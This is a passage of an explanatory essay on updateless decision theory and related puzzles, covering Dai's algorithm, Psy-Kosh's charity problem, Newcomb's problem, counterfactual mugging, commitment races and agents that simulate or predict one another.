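Always answering R and then Y is worth 1. It is an EDT–halving equilibrium because the program can't do better by changing its answers to just one of the questions. It should answer R at once if it is going to choose Y, and it should choose Y if it always answers R at once.

Always answering C, with a plan to choose X, has an expected utility of 0, but it is still a CDT–thirding equilibrium. If the program answers L just once, it will answer C when the owner asks again, and if it answers R just once, it will go on to choose X, so it gets nothing either way. A program using EDT with halving would find that answering L or R with equal probability whenever the owner asks raises expected utility to 5/4. Even giving L and R a probability of 0.05 each raises it to 5 × 0.05 × 0.05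 = 0.0125. But this gain shrinks with the square of the probability, so its slope is zero when both probabilities are zero, and CDT with thirding doesn't count it.

EDT with halving fixes that problem but can't get from R and Y to the best policy. To gain the last quarter of a point, the program has to change both answers together, and it controls only one answer at each question.

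## Choosing one policy for all copies

The program that had to answer L, C or R would have found the policy worth 5/4 if it had chosen both answers together, before being asked either question. It also would not have needed the probability that the owner was asking a second time. Updateless decision theory (UDT) generalises this way of choosing. Its supporters stopped looking for the right location probabilities and tried to do without them.

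### Dai's algorithm

Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) by describing an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, a string of symbols containing all its memories and sensory data. It has to return an output, Y, and the designer has to decide how S should choose Y.

The algorithm also has a list of world programs. Each describes a way the whole universe might be, and some of them call S as a subroutine. If a world contains two copies with the same memories and observations, its program calls S twice with the same X. Running a world program produces an execution history, a full record of what happens in that world. A utility function U assigns a number to every list of histories that has one history for each world program.

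When it receives X, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It takes one possible output, Y, and supposes that S returns Y every time anything calls it with input X.
2. It works out how the world programs would then run. It can rarely be certain, so it gives a probability to each possible list of histories, E. Dai calls the part that supplies these probabilities a "mathematical intuition".
3. It multiplies the utility of each list by its probability and adds the results.
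4. It does the same for every other output and returns the one with the highest total.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total for output Y as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over all lists E,

where M is the mathematical intuition. Dai did not explain how M works, so this is a specification with a large gap in it.

The supposition in step 1 covers every copy that receives X. It can also cover programs that never call S but contain another routine that always gives the same output as S, such as a rewritten version of it.

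The absent-minded driver shows how this avoids the question of location. Suppose S outputs p, the probability of continuing. The world program draws a random number for each exit. It calls S at the first exit and, if the driver continues, again at the second. Both calls have the same input, so both return p. The expected payoff is 4p − 3p², the same as when the driver planned in the bar, and the best output is 2/3. S makes the same calculation at either exit, so its input doesn't need to include which exit the driver has reached.

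The algorithm doesn't update on X either. If a world program never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on its output in any other way, its history is the same whatever Y is. The algorithm can leave that program out because it can't affect which output is best. But a program whose history depends on Y stays in the sum at its original weight, even if the agent's observations show that it doesn't describe the actual world. This matters most when somebody in one possible world predicts what the agent would do in another, as in counterfactual mugging.

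### An algorithm instead of an instance

Slepnev wrote in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) that "you're all your copies at once". Until Sleeping Beauty learns what day it is, she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. On this view, "you" are the algorithm, and there is only one algorithm however many machines run it, just as there is one method of long division however many pupils use it. The question "which copy am I?" therefore plays no part in the decision.

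This is open to doubt as an account of what a running program is, since an instance has a location and perhaps a bank account, which an algorithm lacks. But Slepnev said only that one can *act as if* there were no fact about the day, and for that it is enough that all the instances give the same output for the same input.

In an email that Dai later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a mad scientist uploads someone's mind to a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates, so 91 copies are running. Every copy then guesses whether the die landed on 0, and all of them must give the same answer. If they are right, the scientist will support the person's family.

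Dai would guess that the die did not land on 0, because that guess supports the family nine times in ten and the number of copies makes no difference to the family. Weighting each result by its number of copies gives 0 a probability of 91/(91 + 9) = 0.91, which seems to favour guessing 0, but that guess supports the family only one time in ten.

Suppose the scientist instead gave a dollar to each copy that guessed correctly. Guessing 0 would then earn 0.1 × 91 = $9.10 on average, and guessing otherwise would earn 0.9 × 1 = $0.90. The same method now favours guessing 0 if the agent wants to maximise the total money received by all copies. The number of copies matters here because it affects that total.

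One reader replied that 0.91 may still be the correct belief, as long as the copies remember that the family gets paid once per world and not once per copy. That is compatible with UDT, which is a method for choosing acts and doesn't specify what a copy should believe about the die. But disputes about location probabilities then become disputes about what to value. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai asks whether it is right to treat them that way and, if so, where the preferences would come from.

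### Ten people and a donation

The best-known argument for ignoring an update comes from a puzzle about copies. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the puzzle in 2009, according to *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (Ape in the coat, 2023). An unknown binary digit of pi serves as a coin. On heads, 18 of an agent's copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, 2 wake in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether to pay one dollar to every copy in a green room and take three dollars from every copy in a red room, and carries out the transfers only if they all agree.

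A copy that wakes in a green room gives heads a probability of 0.9. Agreeing then seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60 to the copies as a group. But before anyone wakes, a policy of agreeing is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20. Yudkowsky took this as a reason not to update on waking in a green room.

Another contributor, Psy-Kosh, pointed out that the problem doesn't require copies. Twenty ordinary people could each draw a marble from a bucket containing either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or 2 green and 18 red, and the experimenter could ask everyone who drew green the same question.

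A simpler version appears in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*. Ten people who all want to help the same charity go into separate rooms. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of the ten, chosen at random, becomes a "decider", and on tails nine of them do. The participants learn only their own status, and each decider then says yes or no. The donations are as follows:

| | Heads: one decider | Tails: nine deciders | Average |
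|---|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 | $700 |
| Deciders disagree | cannot happen | $0 | |

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would agree to say no. But each person's chance of becoming a decider was 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails, so by Bayes' rule, someone who becomes a decider should now assign tails a probability of 0.9. Saying yes then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, against $700 for saying no.

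Several readers said the mistake was to assume that everyone else will say yes too. Let P be the chance that the other eight deciders all say yes, if the coin landed tails, and Q the chance that they all say no. For a decider who holds the others' answers fixed, saying yes is worth 10 + 900P and saying no is worth 70 + 630Q. If the others will say no, yes is worth $10 and no is worth $700, so this decider should say no as well. If the others will say yes, yes is worth $910 and no is worth $70. A decider who updates and follows CDT can therefore stick to the good plan of saying no if it expects the others to do so, but would also stick to the bad plan of saying yes if it expected the others to say yes.

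The $910 figure matters most for a decider who follows EDT and treats saying yes as evidence that all the other deciders say yes. One reader proposed dividing each donation by the number of people responsible for it. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110, and saying no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. The division exactly cancels the effect of the update, which made tails nine times as probable as heads.

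The update itself is correct. Suppose an outsider opens one door, chosen in advance, sees whether the person behind it is a decider, and then answers for the whole group. The outsider should say yes after seeing a decider, which happens half the time and is worth an expected $910, and no otherwise, which is worth $700. The average is $805. The information helps the outsider because it is sometimes evidence for heads. In the original problem, whoever gets to answer has evidence for tails, even when the coin landed heads, so acting on it means always saying yes.

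Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014) gives a more extreme version. A million people take part, and the coin has a 1/1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, everyone has to guess the result, but if it lands tails, only one randomly chosen person does. The group wins if everyone who has to guess is right. Someone who has to guess should believe, by about 1,000 to 1, that the coin landed heads. Yet if everyone therefore guesses heads, the group loses 999 games out of 1,000. Nearly all the guesses across those games are still correct, because the one game the group wins contributes a million of them.

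Fallenstein accepts updating to learn what the world is probably like, but not to set the probabilities for this decision. The deciders' choices are linked, so each should count what happens in the cases where someone else has to guess. UDT does this automatically if they all run the same algorithm. Fallenstein's argument depends on the assumption that the choices of the ten people with a charity are linked.

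This complicates Slepnev's claim that the standard theory works wherever there is no copying. The ten people have names and different memories, and none of them doubts who they are. They can still go wrong by updating and then choosing the best act if they treat their choices as linked. Copying makes that link much harder to deny, but ordinary people who reason alike could have the same problem.

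### Two copies with numbers

Dai's original algorithm, now called UDT1, chooses an output only for the input it has received. In 2010 Dai found a problem that UDT1 doesn't solve. Someone makes two copies of an agent, numbers them 1 and 2, and tells each its number. Each chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything.

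Each copy knows which one it is, so it doesn't need location probabilities, but copy 1 still has to work out what its choice of A implies about the same algorithm's output for the input "2". If it concludes that the other copy will also choose A, then by symmetry choosing B would mean that the other copy chooses B, and both options seem worthless. If it concludes that the other copy will choose the opposite, both options seem to earn $10, and it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

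Dai's revision, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. The algorithm lists every map it could be following from inputs to outputs:

| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

It first picks the best map, f, and then looks up the output for its own input. In McAllister's notation, it maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E), where M now depends on the whole map rather than on a single input and output. Two of the maps here are equally good, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If both settle on the third map, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

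Someone could instead build a UDT1 agent whose mathematical intuition, M, gives the right answer in this problem. One participant in the discussion offered this as proof that UDT1 needs no revision. But the designer would have to know the answer already and put it into M, the part of the theory that nobody has specified.

The original algorithm, UDT1, can also fail where one choice is clearly best. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT1 agent may take the $10 if it expects its simulated counterpart to do the same. A UDT1.1 agent compares whole maps from coin results to choices, so it always takes the $20.

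Choosing one policy for both room colours also protects Beauty from Conitzer's tickets, which led EDT into a guaranteed loss because she could see the colour of her room. Before the experiment, the first ticket is worth 21 and costs 20, so she should buy it. A policy of buying the later tickets in both white and black rooms loses 3 on average, and a policy of buying them only in white rooms loses 1.50. She would therefore buy the first ticket and refuse the later ones.

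Choosing a single policy makes the search much longer. An agent with thirty possible inputs and two possible outputs has 2³⁰ maps from inputs to outputs to compare, which is more than a billion. UDT1.1 is therefore more a standard for judging programs than a program anyone could run as written.

### Policies as trees

In 2014, responding to Fallenstein, Slepnev showed that each of these cases can be drawn as a one-player decision tree with chance moves and information sets, without the full formalism of world programs. The player can randomise separately at every decision point. The solution is the ex ante optimal policy, which game theorists had used for the absent-minded driver problem long before UDT.

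For the charity problem, Slepnev treats the ten people as one player. The coin toss comes first, followed by the random choice of deciders. The heads branch then has one decision point, and the tails branch has nine in a row. If all deciders follow the same rule, these points belong to one information set. With y as the chance of saying yes, the expected donation is

½ × [100y + 700(1 − y)] + ½ × [1,000y⁹ + 700(1 − y)⁹].

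This is highest at y = 0, where it is $700. Randomising doesn't help, because it makes nine deciders likely to disagree.

The numbered copies need one information set for each number. If one copy chooses A with probability a and the other with probability b, the chance that their choices differ is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which reaches 1 when one always chooses A and the other always chooses B. Without the numbers there would be only one information set, so both copies would choose A with the same probability a, and the chance that their choices differ would be 2a(1 − a), which is at most 1/2. Knowing their numbers is therefore worth an extra $5 to each copy on average, but only if they choose a policy for both numbers together.

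The model needs a tree in which every path has a definite outcome, but it doesn't need a probability for being at one point of an information set rather than another. The tree is sometimes hard to draw. If a predictor simulates the player, the simulation needs its own decision point. Slepnev also left out cases in which the player could settle the uncertainty with a longer calculation.

### What remains of expected utility theory

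In the tree model, UDT keeps nearly all of VNM theory. The agent has a utility function over complete histories and a prior probability for every chance event, and it ranks policies by expected utility. Its preferences among the resulting lotteries satisfy the independence axiom. Slepnev's complaint about location probabilities doesn't apply to the prior probabilities of chance events, because they don't depend on the choice the agent is about to make.

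The agent uses an observation to find which line of its policy to follow, instead of updating its probabilities and then looking for the best act. When it chooses the policy, it still counts possible worlds that conflict with the observation. A policy can prescribe different acts for different cards, and in an ordinary card game an agent following the best policy plays each hand just as a player who updates would. This answers one critic's objection that somebody in a casino surely wants to notice what has happened.

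Dai's 2009 version departs further from VNM, because its utility function applies to lists of histories. How much the agent values events in one possible world can therefore depend on what happens in another, as it did for the couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston. If the agent's preferences about each world don't depend on what happens in the others, Dai's function reduces to a probability for each world program and a utility for each history. This is expected utility maximisation, applied to outputs or policies.

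### Agents with different goals

UDT1.1 works for the numbered copies because both have the same code and want the same things, so each can calculate the best map and rely on the other to find it too. Agents with different goals have no single quantity to maximise. Dai suspected in 2010 that reasoning about linked choices would never be enough to produce a fair outcome among such agents, since that reasoning had failed even for two copies with one goal. An alternative was to specify a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then work out how to get them to accept it.

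The makers' goals matter too. A participant in the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagined two people who each build an AI. The AIs will play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code, and each person will receive what their own AI earns. If these people would refuse to cooperate in such a game themselves, it seems they should build AIs that refuse, even if this takes a special exception in the code. The participant then suggested that an AI could avoid needing exceptions by doing whatever its creator would want, a rule someone else named "pass the buck" decision theory.

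Even agents that all follow UDT may fail to cooperate if some can think for longer. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai describes two UDT agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in which one has far more computing time. The agent with more time is likely to simulate the other while working out the consequences of its own options, and so discover the other's choice. It then treats that choice as fixed, and the best response to a fixed choice in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

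Dai's proposed fix, UDT2, lets an agent choose what program to turn itself into and how long to think first. The slower agent could become a program that cooperates only if both agents turn into that same program before a deadline. The faster agent's best option would then be to become that program too. But Dai could not state the theory precisely, and was "not very happy with it" when reposting it.

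Another difficulty is that when most agents in a population follow UDT and a few follow CDT, the CDT agents can earn more. Suppose nobody can tell which are which, and random pairs play the game in which each agent either sends the other a million dollars or takes a thousand. If 99% of agents follow UDT, and a UDT agent can count on the others to choose as it does, sending earns it $990,000 on average. Taking would earn it only $1,000, because the other UDT agents would take as well. The UDT agents therefore send, while the CDT agents take and average $991,000.

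Dai still counts this among UDT's unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. A CDT agent in this population would have good reason not to become a UDT agent or let one decide for it, and Dai asks how we know we aren't in its position.

One reply is that the UDT agents want money for themselves, not more money than their neighbours, and they earn far more by sending than they would if they all took. They could also refuse to send in order to discourage anyone from creating CDT agents, though this would have no effect if those agents arose by random mutation. And the CDT agents' advantage disappears if agents can inspect one another's code. These replies defend sending as the right choice for a UDT agent, but they don't show that UDT would spread or survive. If earnings determined how many copies of each program ran in the next round, the share running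 CDT would slowly rise.

### Committing too early

An agent that sticks to a policy can benefit from how others respond to it. In an example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to retaliate if Bob steals from her. Once he has stolen, retaliating would only add to her losses, so under CDT she should let it go, and Bob can predict this. Suppose she loses 20 from the theft and would lose another 50 by retaliating. If a firm policy of retaliating cuts the chance of theft from 100% to 5%, her expected loss falls from 20 to 0.05 × 70 = 3.5. Under UDT she should adopt the policy and retaliate even if Bob steals anyway.

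But if Bob has already committed to stealing no matter what she does, she loses 70 by following her policy. Each wants to commit first and have the other adapt. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who choose by consequences may rush to make commitments, sometimes with disastrous results.

A game about dividing $10 has the same structure. Two players each write down a sum, and both get what they asked for if the total is at most $10. Otherwise they get nothing. In a version Slepnev listed among UDT's open problems, a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9, knowing that it will predict the demand and settle for $1. If both players choose the policy of demanding $9 whatever the other does, both get nothing.

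UDT makes it harder to avoid a race to commit first. An agent that chooses its whole policy from its prior beliefs has to decide how to treat other agents before using anything it learns about them. Its policy could be to wait and respond, but then it may lose to an agent that committed earlier. Copies with a common goal and a common prior don't face this problem, because each can work out the policy the others will choose.

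Martín Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), accepts that an agent should be updateless if it wants only to maximise expected value according to its given prior. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would be more likely to miscoordinate and because bad early beliefs could lock them into policies that later evidence would not change. Yudkowsky, as Soto paraphrases him, expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to reach an efficient agreement. Such an agreement would prevent both players from ending up with nothing, but splitting $10 into $9 and $1 is as efficient as splitting it evenly, so each player has a reason to hold out for the larger share.

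### Commitment and rational choice

One response to these disputes is to treat UDT as a theory of which commitments are worth making, and to treat what it is rational to do after making them as a separate question. According to LessWrong, a UDT agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, without having to think of them all in advance. A critic could agree that the ten people should bind themselves to say no and still hold that a decider who is free to choose has some reason to say yes.

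Anthropic decision theory, a related proposal, relies on agents' beliefs that their decisions are linked. Armstrong (2011) similarly claims only that following it allows certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. The philosopher Christopher Meacham goes further and defends a theory of rational choice on which agents should do what they would earlier have wanted to bind themselves to do.

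The commitment view makes UDT easier to accept, but it has to specify when the agent makes the commitment. A CDT agent that expects to be copied has a reason to commit both future copies to sending each other a million dollars, since its choice now will affect both. After the copying, neither copy can affect the other, so according to CDT, a promise to send would cost it a thousand dollars and gain it nothing. UDT recommends sending whether the agent decides before or after the copying. "Do what you would have committed to" therefore gives the same advice as UDT only if the imagined commitment comes early enough to govern every copy.

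A designer can meet that condition by choosing the policy before the program runs. If the designer cares only about the copies' total earnings, even CDT favours building a program that sends the money. The designer can accept that reasoning without deciding whether an instance that later sends it is choosing rationally or just carrying out a good plan.

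## Predictors and simulations as copies of the agent

A designer may intend to run a program only once, but anyone else with the code can run it first to find out what it will do. Slepnev counts powerful predictors as another form of copying, because a problem about a predictor can often be restated so that the predictor contains an indistinguishable copy of the agent. If so, the argument about copying applies to any agent that others can predict well. Restating the problem this way is easy when the predictor runs the agent, but much harder when it only reasons about the agent.

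### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known problem about prediction, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left the box empty.

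EDT recommends one-boxing. If the predictor is never wrong, an agent that one-boxes can expect $1,000,000 and an agent that two-boxes can expect $1,000. CDT recommends two-boxing, because the agent can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever is there.

Now suppose the predictor works by running the agent's program in a simulation of the same scene, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes. An instance that sees the two boxes can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. Cooper and colleagues work through the case where it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. If the instance is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. CDT therefore values one-boxing above two-boxing by

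0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The probability doesn't have to be 1/2. One-boxing has the higher value whenever the probability of being the simulation is more than 1/1,001.

The calculation assumes that the simulated agent wants the *real* agent to be rich, and this assumption matters much more. The simulated agent will never hold the money, and the predictor may switch it off as soon as it has chosen. If every instance wants money only for itself, one-boxing gains the simulation nothing and still costs the real agent $1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing again.

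Elga's story about Dr Evil assumes that he cares what happens to him even if he is the duplicate, since that fear is why he surrenders. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that threatening to torture a simulated agent is useless if the agent cares only about the real world. They think it natural for a designer to give an AI that kind of goal. The same goal would give the simulation in Newcomb's problem a reason to one-box.

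If the predictor sometimes guesses, the probability of being the simulation is disputed. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin, fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. It is right 75% of the time, so before the toss the expected value of one-boxing is $750,000 and that of two-boxing is $251,000. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once or twice. Thirders put the probability of being the simulation at 1/3 and halvers put it at 1/4. CDT recommends one-boxing at either probability.

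But if the transparent box holds $400,000, thirding and halving lead to different choices. One-boxing is still the better policy, with an expected value of $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. With thirding, CDT recommends one-boxing, which comes out ahead by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $400,000, or about $66,667. With halving, CDT recommends two-boxing, because ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $400,000 is −$50,000. As in the absent-minded driver problem, CDT recommends the best policy only when combined with thirding.

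### How far location beliefs can rescue CDT

An agent's choice is often linked to something that is not an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues describe this link with a dependence function, which takes the agent's policy and returns the probabilities of the other thing's actions. For an exact copy, the function returns the policy unchanged.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason alike. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and has to decide twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each waking with probability

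F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each waking, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were seven instances of her, six of them in her sister's simulations. Thirding then assigns probability 6/7 to her being in a simulation, where cooperating might lead Theodora to cooperate.

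Dorothea's expected payoff, judged in advance, is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. CDT with thirding gives her no reason to abandon this policy, but it also gives her no reason to abandon always defecting, worth 2.08, or cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is worth 1.68 and is her worst policy. This is because CDT with thirding tests only the slope of the expected payoff, which is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

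Cooper and colleagues prove three general results of this kind:

- If some rule applied to a fixed number of simulations of the agent would reproduce each dependence function, CDT with thirding is compatible with every ex ante optimal policy. Such a rule exists exactly when the function is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients.
- If the dependence functions are only continuous, simulations can approximate them as closely as one likes. Some sequence of policies that CDT allows in the approximate problems then converges to the ex ante optimal policies of the real one.
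- If the dependence functions are differentiable, meaning that they have a well-defined slope everywhere, there are location beliefs that make every ex ante optimal policy compatible with CDT in the original problem. These beliefs give more weight to positions where behaviour responds strongly to small changes in the agent's policy.

The resulting probabilities are hard to take literally as beliefs about where one is. Theodora doesn't run any simulations in the story. And if Dorothea imagined that her sister ran a fourth simulation at each waking and ignored it, her probability of being in a simulation would rise from 6/7 to 8/9, but the same policies would pass the test. The probabilities look more like a device for making a causal calculation agree with the slope of the ex ante payoff.

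The method fails if the dependence function is discontinuous. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it expects the agent to drink with any probability above zero. Drinking safe wine is worth 1, not drinking 0, and drinking poison −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy is certain that the wine is safe, so CDT recommends drinking. Cooper and colleagues prove that location beliefs cannot prevent this if they meet two mild conditions: they give some probability to being an exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a position that the agent's policy rules out.

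The method also fails if the simulation and the real agent can't randomise independently. In another example, an agent can pay $1 for one of two boxes or walk away. A predictor has run a simulation of the agent and put $3 in the box the simulation did not take, or in a random box if the simulation walked away. If the two instances randomise independently, picking a box at random has an expected value of $1.50 − $1 = $0.50. If they share a random seed, they always pick the same box, which is therefore empty, so the best policy is to walk away. But a CDT agent never settles on that policy, because if it expects to walk away, it believes each box has an even chance of holding $3 and so wants to buy one.

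### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the simulation and the real agent see the same boxes. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduces a problem in which they can receive different evidence. A predictor that never lies tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first learns of this when the predictor announces that the coin has landed tails and asks for the money.

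Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the coin lands heads, paying costs the agent $100 and changes nothing else. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT therefore recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying.

Suppose that, on tails, the predictor finds out what the agent would have done by simulating it and telling the simulation that the coin landed heads. The real agent hears "tails" and its copy hears "heads", so an instance that hears "heads" is either the real agent after heads or the copy after tails. Each world contains one such instance, so halving and thirding both give each possibility a probability of 1/2. Paying is then worth $4,950 even under CDT, the same as before the toss.

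The agent has a causal reason to pay only if it doubts what it hears. Nesov specifies an honest predictor, but a simulation that hears "heads" when the real coin landed tails has heard something false. An agent that was certain the announcement was true would conclude that it was not the simulation and keep its $100. The causal reason for paying therefore exists only if the predictor gets its answer in a particular way and the agent knows it.

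Extra simulations can also lead a causal reasoner to accept a bad deal. Suppose the predictor asks for $101 on heads, and on tails gives the agent $100 only if two separate simulations of it both agree to pay. A policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But an agent that uses thirding assigns probability ⅔ to being one of the simulations. If it expects the other instances to pay, it values paying at ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33.

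Other arguments for paying don't require a simulation. Anyone who knew about the arrangement before the toss would want to commit to paying, for example by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused. An AI that could rewrite itself could commit without a contract. An AI that refused to pay would fail Slepnev's test of reflective consistency, because it would rewrite itself to pay if it expected such a deal.

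One reader compared the problem to a friend who, while you are out, spends $100 on your behalf to buy one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and the friend would like the $100 back. Some readers thought you should repay it, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when your friend bought it. Others replied that you have a friendship to protect. The cases also differ because your friend would presumably have given you the winnings even if you weren't the kind of person who repays.

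One argument against paying is that an agent is free to care only about what actually happens, and once the coin has landed heads, nobody can get the $10,000. Supporters of paying have tried to show that this attitude loses money in a symmetrical version of the problem. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that pay gain $9,900 every time, while agents that refuse get nothing. However, an agent that expects to decide the same way whichever side comes up can treat paying as evidence that it will receive the $10,000, so it has a reason to pay even if it cares only about the actual world.

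A second objection involves another predictor, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If the agent meets this predictor with probability r and the original one otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − r) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × r. Paying is the better policy only if r is below about 0.33. A supporter of UDT can accept this, because UDT does not imply that an agent should pay under every prior. But an agent that meets the original predictor must then still consider how likely it was to meet the other one.

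### Simulations that the agents watch

Kovarik and colleagues study agents that simulate each other openly. In one case, two AI agents are about to play a prisoner's dilemma, and a device first shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. If the simulated agents have no such device, the simulation doesn't help the real agents cooperate. After watching it, they know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do, so they defect.

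The researchers therefore give the simulated agents the device too, so they also watch a simulation before choosing, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. To stop this from continuing forever, the device refuses each request with a small probability, such as 1%. The agents at the level where it refuses choose immediately. The agents one level up watch them and then choose, and so on up to the real agents, whose choices alone determine the payoffs.

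Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setup is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Let p be the probability that the device runs another simulation when asked. The real agents watch exactly k rounds with probability pᵏ(1 − p). Round k + 1 has the same weight in an endless repeated game where each round counts p times as much as the one before. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

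Suppose the agents have Dorothea's payoffs, and both cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. An agent that has seen only cooperation is real with probability 1 − p. If it is real and defects, it gets 5. If it is simulated and defects, all the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real agents get 2 each. The expected payoff is therefore 5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so cooperation is stable if p is at least 2/3. At p = 0.99, the expected payoff for defecting is 2.03.

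This works without any new decision theory. The agents can both follow CDT, even if their code and goals differ, because each has an ordinary reason to care about what the other will see. Halving and thirding also agree about the agents' location beliefs here, because an agent about to choose knows how many rounds it has watched and faces that choice at most once in any course of events. If the agents also had to consent to each new simulation, they would face that decision repeatedly without knowing how often they had faced it before.

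The equivalence means that the drawbacks of repeated games apply here too. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, and if p is high enough, so are many unfair arrangements. For example, one agent could make the other accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. If everyone knows the maximum number of simulations, cooperation breaks down. Agents that have watched that many know they are real and defect, so agents that have watched one fewer gain nothing by cooperating, and so on down to the first round.

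The agents must also be unable to tell whether they are in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy to arrange in simple cases. Two donors could each give a trusted third party a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs a sum of money, and neither program could tell whether a run was real. But if the programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems to simulate them.

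### Predictors that don't run the agent

A predictor can also work out what a program will do without running it, just as anyone can tell that the sum of two large even numbers is even without adding them. Such a predictor contains no instance of the program that the agent could turn out to be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act as it does, including a prediction. But that makes the idea of a copy much broader, and it doesn't help an agent that already knows the prediction.

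In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a problem of this kind, called Agent Simulates Predictor. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory, and the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The agent runs the simulation and learns the prediction. It then treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent with too little computing power to simulate the predictor might have got $1,000,000.

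*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two mathematical versions of Newcomb's problem, one by Slepnev, in which the agent and the predictor both search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one. The predictor fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will one-box.

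In the first version, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The agent uses the stronger axioms of set theory but can search only proofs up to a certain length. The agent can prove from these axioms that whatever the predictor proves is true, so it can show that the box is full exactly when it one-boxes. It finds no proof that any action earns $1,001,000, but it does find a proof that one-boxing earns $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.

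The second version swaps the two. The agent can now search for proofs without limit, but only from the weaker axioms. It can trace the predictor's calculation to the end and learn whether the box is full, but it can't prove that the predictor is always right. If the box is full, it proves that two-boxing earns $1,001,000, and if the box is empty, it proves that two-boxing earns $1,000. It two-boxes in either case, and the predictor proves that it will, so the box is empty. The agent does well only if it can prove how the prediction depends on its choice before it learns the prediction.

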